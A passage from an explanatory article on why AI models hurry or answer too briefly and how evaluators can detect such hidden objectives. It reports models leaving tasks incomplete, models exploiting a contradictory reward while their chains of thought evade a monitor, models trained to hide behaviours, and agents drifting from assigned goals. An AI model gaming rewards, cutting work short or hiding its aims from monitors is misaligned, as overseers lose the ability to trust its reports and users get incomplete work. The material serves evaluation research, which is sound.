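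The complaints are a poor measure of the harm from lower effort. From 26 March, the bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive by deleting its earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions. Complaints from the first three weeks of March can't have come from the bug or the length limits, but Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in user feedback.

A user who noticed shorter explanations or less careful work could not have known whether the company had changed an instruction, lowered a setting or retrained the model. The changes did not affect the API, through which developers send requests directly to the model, so running the same tasks there could have shown that the fault was in the product rather than the model. Anthropic also says that it used training, along with prompts and product changes, to make its commercial models less verbose, but it has not published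 how that training affected the models' work.

Three months later, Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the old prompt told the model to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some requests, because very complex code may need a longer comment. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code. Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Its April tests had also found no loss at first, so the new result is reassuring only to the extent that the newer tests cover users' work.

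### Hurrying as the context fills

A model's context window is the limited amount of text, including its own output, that it can take into account at once. In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model behaved differently as the window filled up. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to think it was near the limit, even with plenty of room left. Cognition calls this "context anxiety".

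Instructions at the start of the conversation did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from doing this, so Cognition had to add reminders at the end of the prompt as well. Enabling a 1-million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens was more effective, and the model then worked normally. After 150,000 tokens, it would have used 75% of a 200,000-token window but only 15% of the larger one.

Models often get worse as their context grows, but the larger window didn't change the amount of text in use, so the hurry seems to have depended on the model's estimate of how much space it had left. However, Cognition doesn't report how often tasks were left incomplete before or after the change, and the evidence comes from one product. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* now lists Sonnet 4.5 with a 200,000-token window.

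Anthropic has since confirmed the behaviour. In its 2025 prompting guide, it warns that Claude may try to wrap up work as it approaches its context limit, and suggests telling the model that the product will shorten the conversation automatically so that it can keep working. In a later account of building long-running agents, Anthropic reports that this shortening was not enough for Sonnet 4.5. Engineers had to clear the whole context window and start a fresh agent with written notes from the previous one. They could drop this arrangement with Claude Opus 4.5, because that model had largely lost the tendency. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that the behaviour was gone. Neither account explains what changed in training.

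Hurrying near a token limit makes sense if the conversation really is about to end, because a rough but complete piece of work is usually more useful than a careful fragment. The problem Cognition found in Devin was that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and gave precise figures for these wrong estimates.

An ordinary reward for finished work could produce the same behaviour without any reward for speed. Suppose a rushed solution earns 0.6, a careful one earns 1, and running out of space earns 0. If attempting the careful solution carries a 10% chance of running out of space, it earns 0.9 on average and is the better choice. A model that underestimates its remaining space might put that chance at 50%. The careful solution then appears to earn only 0.5 on average, so the model wraps up early. Training runs with a maximum output length create a similar incentive.

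We don't know whether this happened to Sonnet 4.5. Cognition infers some training from the model's other habits. It ran many tool calls in parallel early on and fewer as it neared the limit of its context window, as though it had learned how much text they would return. It also wrote longer summaries when the context window was shorter, and occasionally spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem. These habits are consistent with a model that has learned to manage its context, but we can't tell from them which rewards produced this behavior.

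Anthropic says in its documentation that Sonnet 4.5 and some later models receive a count of their remaining tokens after every tool call, and that it trained Claude to use the count to keep working until the end of a task. It is not clear why a model with access to an exact count would underestimate its remaining tokens, or whether Devin passed the count on in the usual way. If the documentation is right about the training, Anthropic aimed for persistence and got a model that sometimes stopped early.

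The label "side objective" only partly fits this case. If a model would work patiently once it knew how much room it had, its problem is a mistaken estimate, and the result with the larger window points to that explanation. But the reminders in Devin's prompt and the shortened conversations at Anthropic should also have corrected the estimate, and neither fully worked. Either the model gave these corrections too little weight, or it had a habit of finishing early that they did not change.

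### Concise answers to misleading questions

The French company Giskard tests how often language models give false information. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on satirical articles and ironic forum posts in English, French and Spanish. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model answered that Italy did and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

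About half of the 876 trials came with neutral instructions, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user." The rest came with instructions to answer briefly, worded in several ways. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged each answer, and the majority decided. Requests for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, by up to 20%. The other six, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change.

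The reported drop concerns questions designed to draw out a false story. The paper reports no comparable drop on Phare's 679 ordinary factual questions, which come from Wikipedia and the news. The result is therefore narrower than the claim it is often cited to support, that short answers contain more factual errors.

The design also has a weakness. For most models, 446 trials included a request for brevity and 430 did not, so the two groups can't have contained exactly the same questions equally often. If the questions in the brief group happened to be harder, all the models would tend to do worse in that group. The six models without a significant drop make this unlikely as a full explanation. Those six results don't prove that brevity is harmless, though, because at an accuracy of around 70%, a four-point drop would usually not be statistically significant in groups of this size.

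*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), a post on the first results, suggests that a good rebuttal takes more than a few words because the model has to identify the false assumption, explain the error and give the right information. When the options were a short false answer or an unhelpful refusal, models gave the false answer.

However, a rebuttal can be as short as "There is no such plan", and the judges' instructions accepted an answer in which the model only said it was not aware of the event. So the limit did not force any model to invent something. Asking for an answer in a few words may instead suggest that a short answer exists, which would make the model less likely to question the premise. Adding "or say that the question is mistaken" to the instructions to be brief would help to separate the two explanations, because it should make little difference if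 the problem is lack of room.

Both explanations concern prompts that ask for brevity. Training a model to prefer short answers might have the same effect, but Phare doesn't test that. The MATS project found that a length penalty made little difference to how often the model invented facts, but it used ordinary requests, which are a much easier test of honesty than questions with a false premise.

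Dora warns companies to test for factual errors before shortening answers to save money or time. It is unclear how far this warning applies to current products, because the earlier 2025 test excluded reasoning models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) added them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated openly, but not significantly better at handling leading questions with a false premise. The newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. The weakness that brevity exposed therefore seems to persist, but the update does not report a new test of concise instructions, so the effect of brevity on these models is unknown.

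### Dense prose

An answer can be long and still pack too much into each sentence. Clark and colleagues, whose small Qwen model learned to drop optional words under a length penalty, also examined the prose of 14 finished models. Nine were at or near the frontier, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5. The researchers collected 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays, and counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading:

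- relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate"
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- stacks of three or more nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- things as the subjects of verbs that normally need a person or animal, as in "this asymmetry bites"
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically
- pairs of words that rarely or never occur together in ordinary text.

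Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back to see whether the models could have expressed the same content more simply. For almost all of the frontier and near-frontier models, the result had fewer rare word pairs, fewer nouns used as verbs and fewer relative clauses without "that". Machine translation favours common wording, so some of this change would happen to any writer's text. But text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed much less, so translation can't account for all of the change.

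All nine frontier and near-frontier models also used human or animal verbs for things more often than people did, and used rare word pairs more often. These comparisons depend on the human writing chosen. Film and television subtitles stood in for human chat, and Stack Exchange posts for human reports on code. The school students' essays are a closer match because they were written for the same assignments, but adult professionals might write more densely. The comparison of rare word pairs used only these essays.

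Clark and colleagues found that models overuse constructions known to be hard to read. This probably slows reading, but they did not time any readers. Outsiders can repeat the counts, since anyone can pay for access to most of the models.

The cause is much harder to check. Clark and colleagues propose that training on maths, code and reasoning rewards correct answers within limited space and does little to reward answers that are easy to understand. Training on human preferences tends to lengthen answers, so they consider rewards for checkable answers the likelier source of the compression. The Olmo models fit this account, because the difficult features increase from the base model to the instruction-following model and again to the reasoning model. But this compares finished models, whose training differs in more ways than the pressure to save space. The only direct test of a length penalty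 used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its preference for short wording barely spread to unrelated constructions.

Some of the examples also save little or no space. One model wrote "The whole conversation is eating its own tail", when the plainer "We are going in circles" would have been shorter. A length penalty is a much better explanation for dropped words such as "that" than for metaphors like this one. Training may have favoured vivid or punchy writing for other reasons, perhaps because human raters or model graders liked it.

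Making models more capable does not inevitably produce the dense style. Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons, clearly so in eight. Clark and colleagues see this as a sign that developers can reward clear communication, but no one can confirm that unless Anthropic discloses what it changed.

Dense sentences may also be reasonable if they make a text shorter. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares human texts with rewrites by language models that convey much the same information. It uses a model trained on people's eye movements to predict how long each word takes to read. The predicted reading time for the rewrites was longer per word but slightly shorter overall, because they were more concise. For example, 1,000 words at 250 milliseconds each take 250 seconds, while 900 words at 275 milliseconds each take just under 248.

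The two studies disagree about how predictable the models' words are. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* finds the models' words easier to predict from the preceding text than those in the human versions, and attributes the slower pace to longer and rarer words. Clark and colleagues find more surprising combinations of words. A rewrite keeps much of the original's content and structure, so it may not reveal a model's habits in a long coding session. Both studies infer reading effort from features of the text, and neither tests whether people understood what the models wrote.

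## Methods for finding an undeclared objective

Developers can look for an undeclared preference by saving copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and comparing what each one writes. An evaluator without access to the checkpoints can question the model, give it conflicting instructions or change how much it is allowed to write.

### Comparing checkpoints

A reward model trained on human preferences contains no written list of what it rewards. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a program called Obj-Disco that tries to reconstruct such a list from several checkpoints and the reward for each response. It looks for a few objectives, in plain English, whose weighted scores add up to roughly the reward:

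reward ≈ weight 1 × score on objective 1 + weight 2 × score on objective 2 + …

The program adds one objective at a time:

1. It takes 100 random prompts and keeps the 25 where the current list predicts the reward worst.
2. A language model reads how the responses to these prompts changed from one checkpoint to the next and suggests objectives that would explain the change.
3. A judge model scores responses on each suggestion. The program fits the weights on the earlier checkpoints and picks the suggestion that best predicts the rewards at the last one.
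4. The suggestion joins the list only if several judge models score it consistently from its description, and if its average score follows a simple curve over training.

Suppose the list so far contains only accuracy, and two answers are equally accurate, but the shorter one earned a reward of 0.9 and the longer one 0.6 because of their length. The list predicts the same reward for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.15 on one of them. Prompts like this go to the model that suggests objectives, and adding "give shorter answers" to the list would remove the error.

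Chen and colleagues tested the program on rewards that combined three known objectives equally. For summaries, these were thoroughness, clarity and family-friendly language. They then trained one model on the objectives the program found and another on the real reward. The first model's average score on the real reward was consistently more than 90% of the second's. Neither of two simpler methods consistently reached that level. When they had the program find five objectives, the first three closely matched the real ones and the last two were related or narrower.

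The 90% figure includes whatever the model could do before training, so it doesn't mean that the program found 90% of the objectives. If an untrained model earns 0.80 and training on the real reward raises this to 0.88, a model that learned nothing would still score 0.80 / 0.88 ≈ 91%. A test with human judges gave a more modest result. The judges saw a response from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four others. They chose the response from the model trained on the program's objectives 35.6% of the time and the one from the untrained model 20.6% of the time, where chance would be 25%.

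None of the known objectives concerned length. In a case study of a helpfulness reward model, Chen and colleagues published lists of objectives from four runs with the same setup. One list included "Increase response length and verbosity", another mentioned verbosity only in refusals and disclaimers, and the other two named detail and informativeness. An evaluator would therefore need several runs, and might see a length penalty described as a preference for directness. An automatic check of the lists could also miss a length objective, because the study's judge for misaligned objectives had instructions to treat "increase response length" as aligned.

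The program also selects objectives by how well they explain the reward. If outputs shrink because of the loss function, as they did under GSPO, the reward may not contain a preference for brevity that the program could find. A graph of output length across checkpoints would show the change more reliably.

### Asking the model

One possible way to find out what a model was trained to do is to read its chain of thought. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on a reward that contradicted the prompt. The prompt set a word limit, between 909 and 1,472 words depending on the model, and the reward was 1 for exceeding it and 0 for keeping to it. The hidden preference was therefore for length, not brevity. Control models received the opposite reward.

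After 120 training steps, the models trained with the contradictory reward exceeded the limit every time, and the controls never did. Yet their chains of thought were mostly about staying within the limit, even when the answer was three times as long as allowed. Across this task and two others, a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the reward.

Yan and Hewitt repeated the length experiment without stating a limit, which is closer to the case of an undeclared preference. They scored the monitor from 0 to 1 on whether it could tell which reward a model had been trained on. Its score fell from 0.30 to 0.14 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.31 to 0.05 for Nemotron 3 Nano. For GPT-OSS-120B it rose from 0.34 to 0.51, because that model listed many topics to cover, which suggested a long answer. A preference for brevity might be even harder to detect, since a short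 plan looks the same whether the question is simple or the model is skipping necessary work.

The study also had a separate model, GPT-5.6 Terra, write descriptions of the rewards, rather than the trained models. It read outputs from different stages of training along with their rewards and suggested eight descriptions. Yan and Hewitt kept the one that most increased an untrained model's reward when they added it to the prompt.

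The published examples for the length task all get the direction right. One reads "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit". However, GPT-5.6 Terra had been given the limit and a warning that the reward might not match the instructions. There is no overall accuracy figure, and the examples from the coding task are less accurate. The misleading reward there required a program to pass at least one test and fail at least one, but the descriptions mention only the failure. For a control model rewarded for passing every test, one description says that concise responses score well and verbose explanations tend to score poorly. That reward included no preference for brevity, although it penalized outputs that ran out of tokens. An evaluator using this method could therefore report a preference for brevity that the developer never rewarded.

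Yan and Hewitt then trained the models again, adding the description to the prompt for half of the attempts but leaving it out when updating the model. The models learned to mention the reward in their reasoning even without the description in the prompt. On the length task, the monitor's score rose to about 0.85 for two models and stayed at 0.34 for GPT-OSS-120B, which now broke the limit less than half the time. This training makes a known or suspected reward easier to monitor, but it doesn't show that a model can discover its own preferences.

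Other experiments test that ability directly. In one, described in the 2026 paper *Can LLMs Introspect?*, researchers fine-tuned models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for each attribute.

The models then had to say how much weight they had given each attribute. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, their reports correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, while models without the fine-tuning could not guess those weights. Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even in subjects that this training had not covered. The models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing how they decide. An evaluator can use an accurate report either way, but a correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variation in the weights unexplained.

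Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can learn to report a preference accurately through sustained fine-tuning on decisions alone. As training continued, the preference moved to earlier layers, perhaps early enough for the model to put it into words using abilities it already had. If so, a model could act on a preference for some time before it could report it.

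In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a single small add-on that made each copy describe what it had learned. They tested the add-on on 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to disclose them. An auditing agent allowed ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

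Another test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the biases of reward models. With the add-on, it admitted to 16 of 52 habits but never said that its overall aim was a high reward score. A model with a preference for brevity might likewise admit to skipping second measurements without saying that it aimed to finish early, though Shenoy and colleagues did not test brevity. They found that the add-on worked less well on behaviours the original model already had, which is a problem for anyone without a copy of the model from before the length penalty.

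### Putting goals in conflict

Instead of relying on what a model reports, an evaluator can see which of two goals it gives up. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave an AI agent a simulated investment fund and one goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pressed it to pursue profit. Their drift score is

drift = share of budget spent on the assigned goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

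so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. In some runs the agent first pursued profit as a temporary goal and then had to switch. A second score measured inaction, meaning that it failed to sell the shares it no longer needed. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, which matters for brevity because a model in a hurry mostly fails by leaving things out.

At the end of these runs, Arike and colleagues asked each agent what goal it was following. The answers broadly matched the agents' behaviour, but not always. After long temporary phases without outside pressure, GPT-4o drifted more than Claude 3.5 Haiku but stated a wrong goal less often. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues found almost no drift when they put newer models under the original pressure, but several did drift after taking over from a weaker agent that had already drifted.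 Some of these identified the right goal and bought the right shares, but kept the old shares.

These goals came from prompts, so the experiments mostly show how firmly a model follows instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a preference from training because it tests each conflict in both directions. In one pair of tests, a coding agent first had instructions to skip a repeated security check so that the program would run faster, while the code contained comments in favor of security. In the other test, the instructions required the check and the comments favored speed. GPT-5 mini broke the first instruction in every run by the ninth of 12 requests, but showed little drift in the other direction. It evidently valued security over the program's speed, but these tests don't measure how quickly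 it prefers to finish its own work.

The same design could test for brevity in the block-building task:

| Instruction | Pressure in the other direction | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measure each block at least four times | Messages saying that extra readings waste time | Fewer than four readings |
| Measure each block exactly once | Messages saying that single readings are unreliable | More than one reading |

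Each row also needs a run without the messages. If a model broke the first instruction in 40% of runs and the second in 10%, it would seem to lean towards brevity. But the gap could also arise because four readings are harder to keep track of than one, or because the two sets of messages are not equally persuasive. Arike and colleagues could not rule out the second explanation when their agents drifted more in one direction than the other. An explicit instruction may also suppress a preference that acts only when the prompt doesn't specify the number of readings, so a third version should state the goal and leave that number open.

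A model could also rush because of earlier behaviour in the conversation. To test this, an evaluator could use the approach of Menon and colleagues and have the model take over, in separate runs, from an agent that measured everything once and from one that measured carefully. If the model copies whichever agent came before it, its behaviour reflects imitation more than a preference of its own.

### Changing the allowance

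A model may also be brief because its token or time budget is small. Running the same task with larger budgets tests this. Comparing the model with one trained identically but without the penalty helps show whether the penalty caused a difference. The figures below are invented to show how the two methods work together.

| Token budget | Accuracy, trained with penalty | Accuracy, trained without |
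|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 62% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 66% | 74% |
| 32,000 | 66% | 80% |

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model penalised for length looks better because the unpenalised model often runs out of room. With a larger budget, the unpenalised model improves and the penalised model hardly changes. If the penalised model also leaves most of its budget unused, the budget isn't limiting its performance.

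The model could still have lost the ability to do better. The evaluator can check by telling it to continue, verify its answer or work step by step. A large improvement would show that the ability was still there, as the MATS researchers' reordering test did for copying code. The evaluator should also vary the budget stated in the prompt separately from the actual cut-off, because the stated budget may affect the model's output even when the cut-off stays the same.

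The control model needs the same starting point, training problems and number of steps. Yan and Hewitt illustrate why. In their coding task, GPT-OSS-20B produced programs that passed some tests and failed others 67% of the time after training on the misleading reward. The control did so 15% of the time, simply by making mistakes. The misleading reward therefore accounts for about

(0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67 ≈ 78%

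of those programs. They also trained each model three times from different random starting conditions. A single pair of runs can mislead, since two of Lee and colleagues' runs with the same length reward ended more than 20 points apart in accuracy. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model this way, so for them a budget test can establish that a model stops early but not which part of its training is responsible.

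### How scores mislead

Token caps can make low effort look like inability. In the earlier two-block example, the model scored 0.5 for goal-directedness because it built 16.5 cm, halfway between the 15 cm expected from random choice and the 18 cm that its measuring ability predicted. If a cap on the measuring subtask cuts the model off after one reading and the prediction drops to 16.6 cm, the score rises to 1.5 / 1.6 ≈ 0.94, and the model appears to have done nearly all it could. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting unfinished attempts separately from wrong ones and raising the cap until it no longer changes the result.

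A score based only on correctness can miss what a model leaves out. If a safety report should cover ten hazards and the model describes six of them correctly, every statement is accurate but the report is only 60% complete. To catch this, the evaluator has to list the required parts before the test. The test also needs enough tasks that depend on those parts. Otherwise it may miss a small loss, as Anthropic's first tests missed the 3% drop.

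Automated judges add their own bias. A judge that favours long answers exaggerates the harm when a model becomes concise without losing anything useful, and hides the harm when a model skips a necessary check and fills the space with padding.

Scores on AlpacaEval, a widely used test from 2023, depended partly on answer length. The test used a language model as a judge to compare each answer with one from a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that telling a GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. They fitted a statistical model that predicted the judge's choice from which model was being tested, the difference in length and the prompt, then calculated what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. With this correction, the same instructions moved the win rate only between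 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation with rankings based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Correcting for answer length works better for comparing general quality than for finding side objectives. If a short answer loses a comparison because it omits a warning the user needed, part of that loss is correlated with length, and the correction may remove that part. An evaluator studying brevity should therefore report the raw result, the corrected result and a separate measure of completeness.

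Chatbot Arena, the source of those human votes, later added a similar correction that covers formatting as well as length. More recent studies often narrow the judge's task. In Obj-Disco, the judge scores only one objective at a time against a rubric, but its scores correlated only moderately with people's, at about 0.50. Saebo and colleagues found simple pattern matching more reliable than a judge for detecting broken instructions, and used the judge as a second check on whether a violation was deliberate. Much of the evidence on brevity can also be counted, such as the readings a model took, the tests it ran and the required sections it left out.
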